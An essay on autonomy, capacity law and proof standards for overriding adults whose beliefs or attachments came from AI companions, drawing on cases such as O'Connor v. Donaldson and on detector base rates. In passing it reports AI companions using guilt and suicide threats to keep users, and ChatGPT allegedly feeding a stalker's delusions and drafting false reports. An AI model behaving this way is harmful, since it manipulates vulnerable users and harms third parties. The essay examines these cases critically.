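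Mele is also reluctant to say that a person needs any particular history to be autonomous. He imagines Athena, who springs into existence with a full set of values and the ability to shed any of them. He argues that if such a being is possible, she could hold her values autonomously from the start. *Beyond History* takes up Mele's related point that people need autonomy in keeping an attitude as well as in acquiring it. This is useful to someone worried about an AI user, because whether the user can still reconsider a belief is at least as important as how it began, and is easier to find out than what happened in a conversation eight months ago.

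### One belief from a book, the same belief from a companion

Two hypothetical women, Ruth and Ana, believe that today's chatbots are conscious. Ruth got the belief from a philosopher's book, and Ana got it from an AI companion that often described its feelings over several months.

On Frankfurt's account, each woman's belief is her own if she stands by it on reflection. Christman's conditions also require looking at how she came to hold it. Ruth might remember that she bought the book in the weeks after her husband died and skipped the chapter of objections. Ana might remember raising every objection she could think of, then going to the library to check the answers. If so, Ana's belief is more her own than Ruth's, and the fact that it came from a chatbot matters very little here.

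Ana's source creates a risk, however. The text of Ruth's book stays the same whoever reads it and however she reacts, but Ana's companion can adapt to her, and she may treat its statements about its feelings as first-hand testimony. If developers had increased its warmth, and such statements with it, she would be relying on testimony that someone else had shaped. She would surely want to know this, and anyone can tell her. But it wouldn't show that her belief is false. If it is false, Ruth is equally mistaken, and nobody thinks that Ruth's relatives may confine her until she gives up the belief.

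### The user who asked to be changed

A person's history can also include a request to be changed. Consider a man with a violent temper who asks his AI companion to make him patient. For six months it has him describe his quarrels, suggests what the other person might have felt, and reminds him of his aim whenever he starts to rage. He becomes patient, but he also loses interest in the promotion he used to want, and his wife complains that he is not the man she married.

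Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference, meaning one that has adjusted to what is available. A man whose friends have stopped ringing, and who tells himself that friendship was always overrated, may have formed such a preference before he ever opened a companion app. Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their wants.

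Colburn finds that Elster has trouble saying exactly how the two differ. The difference can't just be that the fox's change is unconscious, because hunger and sleepiness also arise unconsciously and nobody thinks they threaten autonomy. Colburn again explains the difference by covertness. The fox could not go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach. The man with the temper knows exactly why he has become patient, and knowing this doesn't undo his patience.

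His new patience is therefore his own, and his wife's disappointment is no reason to undo it. But his request did not cover everything else the companion may have done, such as teaching him to need its approval every night. Mill's discussion of slavery suggests another limit. He would not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because freedom doesn't include being "free not to be free". By the same reasoning, a user's request never to be allowed to reconsider should not bind him if he later wants to.

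The fox's attitude is harder to respect, so some may doubt that lonely people really prefer their AI companions. Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) defines adaptive preferences as preferences that deprived people hold and that perpetuate their deprivation. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks public institutions should respond to these preferences, but by deliberating with the people who hold them and without denying their agency.

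Her essay on autonomy gives the reason. Many girls in poor countries leave school early to marry, and outsiders often conclude that they lack the self-esteem to want anything better. Some of these girls are escaping violence at school, and others have correctly judged that marriage is their best chance of economic security. Outsiders who have decided that a girl's wish is not her own have little reason to ask why she has it, and they may force her back into a violent classroom.

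The parents of the 15-year-old could make the same mistake. She may have stopped seeing her friends because they bully her, in which case the companion is the best company she has. Taking away her phone would then remove that comfort without stopping the bullying. Her parents have the authority to do it, but they should first find out what the companion is replacing.

### The gap in the argument

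Suppose the first three premises are all true of the rescuer, and his belief is not fully his own. That alone would not give his brother, or anyone else who wants to correct the belief, the right to replace it. Similarly, if a swindler talks a man into buying an ugly painting, the man's neighbour does not gain the right to come in and hang a different one.

The word "autonomy" changes meaning during the argument. Christman, in *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, distinguishes autonomy as a psychological condition from autonomy as a right. The condition comes in degrees and varies from one belief to another. Nearly everyone has opinions they absorbed from a parent or an advertisement and never examined, yet they keep the right to decide what to do about them. Under Premise 1, people owe respect to beliefs that are a person's own. The conclusion follows only if they owe respect to no other beliefs,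 which the premise doesn't establish.

Adding "only" would create a worse problem. If the brother hired someone to wear the rescuer down until he stopped believing in the captive mind, premise 2 would also disqualify the rescuer's new opinion, and anyone who disliked that opinion could override it. Deprogramming had the same problem as a cure for thought reform.

The brother could avoid this by claiming to restore the rescuer's own judgement rather than install a better belief. That aim is much more attractive, but it limits his means, because he would have to offer reasons that the rescuer can follow, question and reject. If the rescuer is too ill to do this, the case for making a decision for him rests on his inability to make it himself, not on how he came to hold one belief. The brother also cannot count on the rescuer being grateful later.

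### Rights over one's own mind

Human rights law protects beliefs more strongly than conduct. Article 18 of both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought. Lawyers generally treat the freedom to hold a belief as absolute, so no emergency or public benefit can justify violating it. States may limit how people act on their beliefs, for instance to protect public safety or the rights of others. A court order protecting the rescuer's savings would restrict his conduct, whereas officials who tried to force him to stop believing in the captive mind would violate his freedom of thought.

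Courts have said little about what freedom of thought covers. Scholars usually include freedom from having to reveal one's thoughts, from punishment for them, and from having others impermissibly alter them. Much depends on which alterations count as impermissible. Teachers alter people's thoughts every day. A psychiatrist who medicates a psychotic patient without consent may alter a belief directly, and the law often allows it. If the right ruled out every unwanted change of belief, all such treatment would be unlawful, because the right is absolute and nobody can weigh it against other interests. Its defenders therefore have to draw its boundaries narrowly.

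Some scholars therefore want a separate right to mental integrity, which could cover more and allow exceptions. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, model it on the legal right against significant, nonconsensual interference with the body. They give three reasons for recognising it: some interferences with the mind seem wrong in themselves, it is inconsistent to protect bodies but not minds, and new technology makes protection more urgent. They also discuss the legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who argued in 2014 that criminal law should protect people against serious interference with their minds. Bublitz and Merkel would be stricter about drugs or brain stimulation than about influence that reaches people through their senses, as a chatbot's does.

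The main dispute is over how far a right to mental autonomy should reach. Mendlow (2018) describes it as freedom from the "direct and forcible manipulation" of one's mind. This would cover a deprogrammer who keeps a captive awake for days, but hardly a chatbot that the user can close. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* defends a broader right to form attitudes in light of reasons, which protects people against all "nonrational" interventions. It could apply to an AI companion's guilt trips, but it might apply equally to a sister who cries about the relationship at dinner.

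Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel object that a right to mental integrity would be superfluous, because more familiar rights already explain the wrongs it would cover. They also think it would demand too much, since people influence one another's minds all the time. Aas replies in defence of the right. Istace, in *Protecting the mental realm*, recommends first working out what existing human rights law protects. This is sensible for AI relationships, because the law of fraud and false imprisonment already covers some of the worst conduct by companies and relatives.

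Thomas Douglas's later book offers a standard that is easier to apply. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) summarises it as a right against actions that significantly change people's mental states through processes "insensitive to the reasons" bearing on the change. The standard applies both to whoever produced a belief and to anyone who corrects it. Suppose the provider of the rescuer's chatbot secretly makes it cold and dull, hoping that his devotion will fade. The provider would be changing his mind without giving him any reason to change it. It could instead have the chatbot explain how it produces its replies and why it agreed with him so often. That would give him reasons to consider, and he could still disagree.

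### Love, religion and the commercial product

Attachment needs separate treatment. Frankfurt says that love "is not a conclusion", and that it creates reasons instead of resting on them. Children are valuable to their parents because the parents love them, and that love does not usually come from noticing how valuable the children are. He also says that people cannot start or stop loving simply by deciding to, though they can sometimes arrange their circumstances to make love more or less likely.

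If he is right, nobody can refute the widower's love by showing that his partner has no feelings. But love may still rest on a false belief. A woman who thinks that a lonely engineer in Toronto types her companion's messages is in love with someone who does not exist, and her friends should tell her so. They can correct that belief without trying to end her love. If her love survives the news, they have no error about the engineer left to correct.

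*What can we learn about romantic love from Harry Frankfurt's account* objects that Frankfurt leaves out reciprocity, which many people value most in romantic love. The widower's daughter might say that her father's relationship lacks reciprocity, and she may be right that it is missing something valuable. But people are free to love someone who will never love them back, and their families may not confine them for it.

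Love poses a problem for premise 2, much as religious upbringing did for Delgado's argument. People fall in love because of a voice, a smell or a difficult time in their lives. If bypassing reason meant that an attachment was not one's own, relatives could override most marriages and most religious commitments. According to this parity objection, anyone who would override an AI relationship on these grounds must accept the same treatment of human ones. Khader similarly argues that if ordinary socialisation destroyed autonomy, it would be unclear why anyone should value autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* calls the distinction between influences that undermine self-government and those that merely play a part in it "extremely elusive".

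The best reply is that a commercial provider steers an AI relationship. A wife may flatter her husband or make him feel guilty, but she can't test a thousand versions of herself and keep the one that is hardest to leave. A provider can do something close to that with a companion, and it earns money when users stay. Users see only the companion, so they may not know that the provider is steering it. These differences are real, although some churches and matchmakers also profit from devotion. The reply applies less well to people who build their own companions and choose the settings.

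Mill considered a similar problem. He thought people should be free to gamble, but he was unsure whether others should be free to run a gambling house. He saw "considerable force" in the case for shielding people from "solicitations which are not disinterested". He was more certain that alcohol sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness justified state restrictions on them. But he opposed limiting the number of beer-houses just to make drink harder to get, because this inconvenienced everyone and treated working people like children.

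At most, the commercial reply can justify restrictions on the seller, such as Mill's. If a provider uses guilt to keep its customers, that is a reason to make the provider stop, not to treat the customers as unable to decide whom they love. The parity objection therefore succeeds against overriding the user, but it doesn't rule out restricting the company.

### The widower and his daughter

The widower has thought about his attachment and stands by it. He knows his partner is software, and nothing suggests he would have resisted the relationship if he had paid attention to how it was developing. The attachment is his own on both Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts.

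His daughter might still discover that the app sends sad messages whenever he stays away for a day, because users who receive them come back sooner. She should tell him and let him decide what to do. He might be annoyed and turn off the notifications, or he might leave them on, saying that his late wife also sulked when he was out.

She might also suspect sour grapes, that at 74 he came to prefer a partner on a phone only after deciding that no woman would want him. If so, removing the app would leave him with no partner at all. She would do better to widen his choices, perhaps by driving him to a dance or introducing him to a friend's mother, though he might still prefer his evenings at home.

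Her humiliation is real, but it doesn't give her a right to end her father's relationship. Mill thought that when someone's conduct concerns only himself, others may advise, instruct and persuade him, and may avoid him if they think it necessary for their own good. She can tell her father she thinks he is wasting his evenings, and she can refuse to hear about his partner over Sunday lunch.

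## Evidence: what must be proved, and how surely

The widower's daughter needs no evidence to tell her father that he is wasting his evenings. A relative who wants a judge or a doctor to overrule an adult has to prove something, and there are four things it might be:

- Falsity: the belief is untrue.
- Improper cause: deceit, pressure or manipulation produced the belief or attachment.
- Incapacity: the person cannot understand, weigh and communicate the decision in question.
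- Serious harm: the person, or someone else, will probably suffer it soon.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, the rescuer may be wrong that the chatbot is captive and still manage the rest of his life well.

Judges deciding whether to confine or control an adult mostly look for incapacity, serious harm or both. The falsity of a belief can't be the test, because most competent people believe something untrue and there is no agreed way to determine whether a machine is conscious. Falsity still matters indirectly, because a psychiatrist can hardly diagnose a delusion without some view of what is true. But the diagnosis also depends on how the belief is held, for instance whether any evidence could change the person's mind.

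Improper cause is a flawed reason for confinement because it is hard to prove for a particular person and, as a fact about the past, it never stops being true. Someone whom a chatbot misled in March will still have been misled in March after ten years in hospital. Incapacity and danger can end, and the reason for holding the person then ends too.

### Illness is not enough

Kenneth Donaldson's father thought his son had "delusions" and started proceedings to commit him. In January 1957 Florida sent Donaldson to a state hospital with a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia and held him for nearly 15 years. He had earned his own living for about 14 years before that, and nobody had evidence that he had ever been dangerous. A halfway house offered to take him in, and a college friend asked four times to look after him. The superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, refused every time. Soon after O'Connor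 retired, Donaldson got out and found a responsible job in hotel administration.

In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a state may not simply keep a person in custody who is not dangerous and can live safely outside, alone or with the help of willing relatives or friends. A finding of mental illness does not change this. Confinement that began lawfully must also stop when the reason for it ends.

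The ruling is narrower than it sounds. Donaldson had received no real treatment, so the justices did not decide whether a state could confine a harmless person for treatment. They also noted that someone who isn't suicidal can still be "dangerous to himself" if he is helpless to avoid ordinary hazards.

Hospital staff reported that Donaldson would not acknowledge his illness. Chief Justice Burger thought this relevant to whether O'Connor had acted in good faith. But a healthy man committed by mistake would also deny being ill, so Donaldson's denial is poor evidence of whether he was ill.

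California lets officials detain people who are "gravely disabled", which for decades meant unable, because of a mental disorder, to provide for their own food, clothing or shelter. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Gallinot* (1981) shows how easily officials could decide that someone met this definition. A police officer saw a man behaving apprehensively in a hospital car park and concluded he could not look after himself. Staff held him for 72 hours, gave him large doses of sedatives and other drugs, then certified him for another 14 days. He asked for a hearing, and a judge released him two weeks after his detention began.

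The law required patients to request that hearing themselves, which many were too drugged or distressed to do. The appeal judges based their finding that hospitals made many mistakes partly on the substantial number of patients who were released at or before a hearing they had requested. Those patients may have been the least ill, so their success rate probably overstates the error rate among all patients. Doe was involuntarily confined six more times. The judges still required a neutral person to review every such case by the seventh day, because the state has to justify a detention whether or not the patient can object.

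California has since widened the definition to include people who cannot provide for their personal safety or necessary medical care, and a severe substance use disorder can now be the cause, according to the Los Angeles County Department of Mental Health's *SB 43*. The change took effect in Los Angeles in January 2026, after most counties had postponed it by a year or two, according to Disability Rights California's *SB 43 and CARE Court*. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) traces the wider trend across American states, which emptied their large mental hospitals from the 1960s and have recently made commitment easier again.

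The new wording would cover some chatbot users. San Diego County explains that "necessary medical care" means care that prevents an existing physical condition from deteriorating so far that serious bodily injury is likely. A man with diabetes who stops taking insulin because of a delusion he developed with a chatbot could meet that standard. The rescuer doesn't, because he is spending money but is physically safe. Heavy chatbot use, however compulsive, also doesn't count as a substance use disorder.

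### How sure a court must be

Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him after his arrest for threatening her. He accepted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous. His lawyers argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court compared three standards of proof. In a dispute about money, the claimant must show only that a claim is more likely true than not, and both sides bear about the same risk of a mistake. In a criminal trial, society takes on nearly all of that risk by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. "Clear and convincing" evidence falls between the two, and the Court made it the minimum for committing someone indefinitely to a mental hospital. The Court reasoned that everyone behaves oddly at times, and that a jury should not be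 able to commit a person because of a few odd incidents.

The idea that proof should depend on the cost of mistakes can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a person really needs the intervention, *W* the harm of intervening wrongly, and *M* the harm of failing to intervene when it would have helped. Intervening does less expected harm than holding back when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

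If intervening wrongly (*W*) is as bad as missing a case (*M*), the intervener needs to be more than 50% sure. If wrongful confinement is three times as bad as a missed case, the threshold rises to 75%. An unneeded on-screen suggestion to take a break might be only a fiftieth as bad as a missed case, so about 2% would be enough. People will disagree about the weights, but the formula lets them see where they disagree. The less effective a treatment is, the stronger the proof it needs, because *M* counts only the harm that the intervention would have prevented.

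The justices declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt. They said that psychiatric diagnosis rarely allows such certainty and that the standard could leave people who desperately need care untreated. They also expected professional review and the concern of family and friends to correct mistaken commitments. Donaldson's case, which they had decided four years earlier, is strong evidence against that expectation. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a law article on the ruling, argues that they should have chosen the criminal standard. The lower standard is easier to defend for a short commitment with an early hearing than for the indefinite one Addington faced.

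### Capacity and unwise decisions in England

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers people who cannot make a decision themselves. It presumes that every adult has capacity. An assessor must try all practicable ways of helping the person decide before concluding that they lack capacity, and may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain, or use and weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Judges decide this on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than Addington's. Separate mental health legislation lets doctors detain people on the basis of disorder and risk, even if they have capacity.

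The Court of Protection, which handles disputes about mental capacity, has a test for whether a person can make their own decisions about using the internet. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, social media and the internet* describes how Mr Justice Cobb devised it in two linked 2019 cases, *Re A* and *Re B*. The person has to understand, among other things, that other people may pass on what they post, that privacy settings exist, that strangers online may lie about who they are or exploit them, and that some material could get them into trouble with the police.

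Cobb considered adding the risk that internet use can be addictive or psychologically harmful, but decided against it. Many people with capacity never think about that risk or don't care about it, so ignoring it cannot show that someone lacks capacity. By the same reasoning, a daughter who proves that her father has given no thought to becoming dependent on his AI companion has not shown that he lacks capacity.

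The rest of Cobb's list concerns people at the other end of the conversation, so a judge considering a chatbot would need a different list. It might include that a program writes the replies, that the replies can be false, that the program tends to agree with the user, and that the provider can change or withdraw it. It should not require a correct opinion about machine consciousness. Someone who can use all that information and still believes the chatbot is conscious may be mistaken, but they can make the decision.

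Capacity is assessed separately for each decision, which can produce odd results. Cobb observed that Miss B might be able to consent to sex but unable to decide whom to have it with. Likewise, the rescuer could be able to decide where to live but not whether to buy another computer. A finding that he lacked capacity to decide about the computer would not allow anyone else to decide where he lives.

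People can also have capacity and still be at risk. Chambers and Partners' *Re W* summarises a 2025 case in which the Court of Protection found that a 32-year-old woman with a learning disability had capacity to decide to have sexual relationships and to marry. The court accepted that she remained vulnerable and would need support.

### When someone else is in control

The High Court can protect adults who have no mental impairment but live under another person's control. It does so through its inherent jurisdiction, a power that comes from case law rather than statute. The leading case is *DL v A Local Authority* (2012). A council alleged that a man in his fifties threatened his elderly parents, controlled who could visit them and pressed his father to sign over the house. The Court of Appeal held that the Mental Capacity Act 2005 had not abolished the power, so judges could restrain the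 son without finding that his parents lacked capacity. Here the improper cause of a decision does matter, but the order mainly restricts the person applying the pressure, so that the victims can decide freely.

Impairment and pressure often occur together. Cobb accepted that Miss B's father and a Mr C, who messaged her continually, had influence over her, but he found that her impairment better explained why she couldn't decide. A lawyer acting for a chatbot user's family would have to make the same choice. The capacity test applies if the user is ill. If he is well but under pressure, the family must say who is pressuring him, and the High Court has so far used its power against people. It is an open question whether a judge could use it to restrain a provider whose AI companion threatens suicide when a user tries to leave.

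Romance fraud is the nearest precedent. A swindler pretends to love someone he has met online and then asks for money, and the victim may defend him against relatives who doubt him. Cobb's test requires a person to understand that people online may lie to them and exploit them. Many victims understand this in general but don't believe it of the man they love. They usually have capacity, so the law leaves them largely free to pay.

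The UK Supreme Court took that position about payments in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), a case about a different kind of deception, in which fraudsters persuaded a woman to send £700,000 abroad. The court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction and need not consider whether it is wise. But since October 2024, British regulations have let banks delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer. Like the brief check that soft paternalism allows, this delay needs little proof because it is short and leaves the final decision with the customer.

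The comparison with romance fraud fails in an important respect, because the rescuer buys real computers from honest shops and no swindler receives the money. In a romance fraud, investigators can show the victim that the photographs belong to someone else and the bank account to a gang. A bank would have no reason to suspect fraud in the rescuer's case, so the British delay would not cover him.

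No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether an adult lacked capacity or needed a guardian because of a relationship with a chatbot. The closest is an order protecting a woman from a chatbot user. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her claim that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a San Francisco judge ordered that his account stay blocked and that OpenAI give her lawyers his chat logs. The judge acted within days of the lawsuit, before the allegations had been tested at trial. The order limited what the man could do to her, but it did not depend on his capacity or aim to change his beliefs.

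### Logs, relatives and interviews

Chat logs are unusually good evidence of what a user and a chatbot wrote, because nobody wrote them for a court. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) describes a young woman who became psychotic while using ChatGPT. The chatbot told her that a "full consciousness download" of her brother was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. Without the log, a doctor might have heard only one of these statements. But she was also short of sleep, taking prescribed stimulants and prone to magical thinking, so the log could not show what made her ill.

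A log can also mislead a reader who doesn't know what kind of conversation it records. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They excluded 41 of 155 transcripts because they contained only role-play, in which a user's words may belong to a character, and also left out people who had shared only screenshots of fragments. The parents of the 15-year-old might find a page in which she begs a vampire never to let her go. They should find out whether it comes from a story before treating it as a confession, and a few screenshots may not be enough to show this.

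Relatives know what the person used to be like and see things that never appear in a chat, such as unpaid bills. Their evidence is most useful when it describes events. Donaldson's father offered a label, "delusions", whereas the state at Addington's trial described threats, assaults in hospital and damaged property, none of which Addington disputed. The rescuer's brother would do better to bring dated receipts and notes on how much the rescuer sleeps than to testify that he "isn't himself". As in the Katz case, a relative's distress is weak evidence of whether someone can make a decision.

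A clinician can test capacity by asking the person to explain the decision, its risks and the alternatives. The clinician could ask the rescuer how he will pay his rent when the money runs out, and what would persuade him that the chatbot isn't conscious. Sensible answers are strong evidence of capacity, even if his plan is foolish. As in the Fishman case, the clinician doesn't need a theory of what caused his belief.

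Even a thorough assessment can leave room for disagreement. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection judge reaches different conclusion to psychiatrist* reports a case about an autistic young man's internet use. His psychiatrist, who had long known the case, said that an attachment disorder gave him a "very powerful urge and need to form relationships", so he might not consider the risks in the moment. The judge disagreed about his capacity. Whether a strong need for company stops someone from weighing risks is a matter of judgement, even when the need itself is easy to observe.

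### What an automated flag is worth

Providers can search far more conversations than any clinician could. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, one of the researchers suggests that companies might use warning signs in chats to restrict access or alert a child's parents, but adds that they still need data on when to do so.

Nguyen and colleagues tested part of this idea. They defined 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the AI about one's feelings, and labelled them by hand in 114 conversations from 110 adults. At least one behaviour appeared in 63% of the conversations, but harm related to the relationship appeared in only about 11%. The most common behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion. The widower does that every evening, so a detector for it would flag him correctly, but his daughter could not learn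 from the flag whether he needs help.

Open AI models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours well enough to meet the researchers' criteria. They missed all six instances of the other two, which were users saying they had no need to talk to anyone else and users returning compulsively. These were the rarest behaviours, so the result may reflect a shortage of examples, but both are close to what the 15-year-old's parents fear most.

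The scores for the other 12 also make the detectors look better than they would in real conversations. The researchers reported the best of many configurations for each behaviour, and one in five messages in their test sets showed the behaviour in question. The behaviours are much rarer in real conversations, where users deferred to the AI about their feelings in only 87 of 12,726 messages. The best detector for this scored 0.93 on a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found. If both shares were 93% in the test, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.75% of the other messages. At that rate, it would produce about 81 correct flags and 221 wrong ones in the full set, so about 27% of its flags would be correct. The true figure could be better, because the researchers filled half of each test set's negative examples with similar-looking behaviours.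 They warn against reading their scores as estimates of real-world precision.

The same problem affects any search for a rare condition. Suppose a provider screens 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15% are affected. The detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of affected users, and 99% specificity, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 1,350 of the 1,500 affected users, but also 9,985 of the 998,500 unaffected ones. Only about 12% of the users it flags are affected.

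The figure of 0.15% matches OpenAI's estimate of the weekly ChatGPT users who show heightened emotional attachment. Attachment alone is no reason to coerce anyone, so the company's estimate for signs of psychosis or mania, 0.07%, is more relevant to forceful interventions. It makes the result worse:

| Share of users affected | Specificity | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
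|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 0.07% | 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 0.07% | 99.9% | 630 | about 1,000 | 39% |

Repeated screening adds errors. If a detector with 99% specificity checked everyone weekly and its mistakes were independent, an unaffected user would have a 41% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as novelists and role-players.

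Human review helps. Suppose clinicians assess the 11,335 people flagged in the first example, recognising 90% of those who are affected and clearing 90% of those who are not. About 55% of the people they confirm would really be affected. That might justify a phone call, but it falls well short of clear and convincing evidence. For a service with 700 million weekly users, clinicians would also have to assess almost 8 million people.

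Nguyen and colleagues conclude that more intrusive interventions should require stronger proof, and that automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes one. The figures support this conclusion. A flag that is wrong seven times out of eight may still justify showing someone a message about taking a break, because a mistaken message only annoys them for a few seconds, but it would be a terrible reason to send the police.

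### Matching proof to force

The scale below applies the same principle to other interventions. Its lower rows follow American law fairly closely, while the upper rows are a proposal.

| Intervention | What the intervener should have to show | How surely |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to the person | A sincere worry | No proof needed |
| A suggestion in the chat to take a break | A recurring pattern of use | An automated flag is enough |
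| Delaying a large payment for a few days | Specific facts suggesting delusion or deceit | Reasonable grounds |
| Suspending an account, or alerting someone the user has not chosen | A risk of serious harm that the step would reduce | More likely than not, after a person has reviewed the evidence |
| Emergency detention for up to 72 hours | A mental disorder that makes the person dangerous or gravely disabled | Probable cause, with a neutral hearing soon afterwards if detention continues |
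| Court control of property | Inability to manage money or resist undue influence, and a serious loss | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Longer confinement and treatment | A mental disorder, together with danger or grave disability | Clear and convincing evidence, with regular review |

Emergency detention requires less proof than taking control of someone's savings, although it is more forceful. An emergency leaves no time to gather better evidence, and the lower standard is acceptable only because the detention ends within days. If officials could keep renewing a 72-hour hold on the same evidence, they could confine someone long-term without the proof that long-term confinement requires.

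The rescuer's brother can talk to him today. The receipts would also justify asking a bank to pause the next large payment, though the bank may have no legal power to do so unless fraud is suspected.

The brother would need much more evidence to get control of the savings. The receipts show that the money has gone, but people with capacity also spend their savings unwisely. A judge would need to know whether the rescuer can still understand his accounts and consider that he might be wrong about the chatbot. A clinical interview could provide that evidence, and chat logs might support it, for instance if they show him planning to spend his rent money because he believes the captive mind can't wait. If the judge is convinced that the rescuer lacks capacity, an order covering the remaining savings would be enough, and it should leave the rescuer free to keep talking to the chatbot and believing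 it is captive.

Nothing so far justifies detaining him. He has a home, he feeds himself, and he hasn't threatened anyone. That would change if he stopped eating to save money for more computers, or wrote that he would break into a data centre and hurt anyone who got in his way. His brother should then call for emergency help at once, without waiting to find out whether the chatbot gave him the idea.

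## Help the person can refuse: the user, relatives and clinicians

If a neighbour found the rescuer's receipts in a recycling bin, he would have the same evidence as the rescuer's brother, but most people would say it was none of his business. He lacks standing, the entitlement of a particular person or body to intervene. Standing can be legal, like a judge's power to appoint a conservator, or only moral, like a friend's right to ask an awkward question.

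People can have standing because the life is their own, they are close to the user, they have relevant expertise, they helped cause the harm, or the law gives them authority. Any of these grounds can conflict with the user's interest.

Users sometimes act against what they want for their own lives. Namvarpour and colleagues quote a post by a teenager who felt they had "turned against the person I want to be". Relatives have needs of their own. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) examines AI tools for people with cognitive impairments. Caregivers feared that AI would weaken relationships that were already fragile, and they valued tools that cut long chats short. Users did not always welcome the interruptions, especially when the AI was easier to reach than a person. A caregiver who wants the chats to stop may be right about the danger, but may also miss being the person the user turns to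 with questions.

Someone with standing to offer help must still justify the particular help they propose, because they may have other motives. Experts know things that families don't, but a counsellor who charges by the day has a financial reason to find a problem. A provider whose chatbot reinforced a delusion ought to help put things right, but it also has a lawsuit to avoid, and closing the account may look safer than helping the user. Parents can use their legal authority just to get a quiet house.

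### Binding one's later self

The user has the strongest standing to intervene and rarely needs anyone's permission. Someone who wants to see less of a companion can delete the app, but that doesn't help people who know they will want it back later. Homer's Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens, and told them to ignore him when he begged for release. Psychiatry has a version of this called a self-binding directive, in which a patient who is well asks clinicians to admit or treat them in a future crisis, even if the patient refuses at the time. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, someone from the treatment team also signs the directive, and the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances they wrote it for.

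*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 932 people with the condition, 77% of whom favoured these directives. Among the 463 supporters whose reasons the researchers could analyse, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 said that their thinking when unwell was valid. Past detention doesn't seem to have put people off, since 36% of these supporters had experienced it, compared with 25% of the opponents. But the researchers recruited through a charity's mailing list and only about 6% of those contacted completed the survey, so the figures may not hold for patients in general.

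Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. One patient said that without the directive, doctors would have had to wait for signs of danger, and added, "I just don't reach that level". The patient's earlier consent replaces some of the proof the law would otherwise require. But professionals found it hard to decide when to activate a directive, and very few Dutch patients have written one. The researchers found their patients through professionals, so they may have missed people who regretted signing.

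*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* raises a deeper difficulty. The patient will probably still be legally competent when others enforce the contract, so one competent decision overrules another, and it isn't obvious why the earlier one should take priority. The best answer is that bipolar disorder comes in episodes, so patients recover, often many times, and can say from experience which of their two opinions they keep returning to.

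Gamblers can block their own access to gambling without a diagnosis. In Britain they can register with GAMSTOP, a free scheme that blocks them from all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. They cannot cancel during that time, and afterwards the block stays in place until they ask to lift it and wait another day. Such schemes don't keep everyone out. In *One Decade of Self Exclusion*, Nelson and colleagues (2010) interviewed 113 people who had banned themselves from Missouri's casinos, and half of those who tried to get back in succeeded. Most of the people interviewed had still cut down on gambling, which the researchers credited more to signing up than to enforcement.

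A similar instruction for AI companions would be even easier to get around, because a user can open another chatbot in seconds. It might still help someone who wants it to. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) describes a "digital safety plan" proposed by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues. A patient, ideally with a clinician, lists the themes of past delusions and the early warning signs, gives the AI permission to "gently intervene" if these return, and writes a message to their later self.

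If the rescuer recovered, he could write a stronger instruction along these lines:

- **Trigger.** I have slept less than four hours for three nights running, or spent more than $500 on equipment for an AI.
- **Who decides.** My brother and my doctor must both agree that this has happened. Software may alert them but may not decide.
- **What they may do.** They may lock my chatbot accounts and hold my credit card for 14 days.
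- **What they may not do.** They may not delete my conversations, or tell my employer.
- **Cancelling.** When the trigger has not occurred, I can cancel this with a week's notice. During the 14 days I cannot cancel it alone, but I can ask for an independent clinician, who must end it if I am well.

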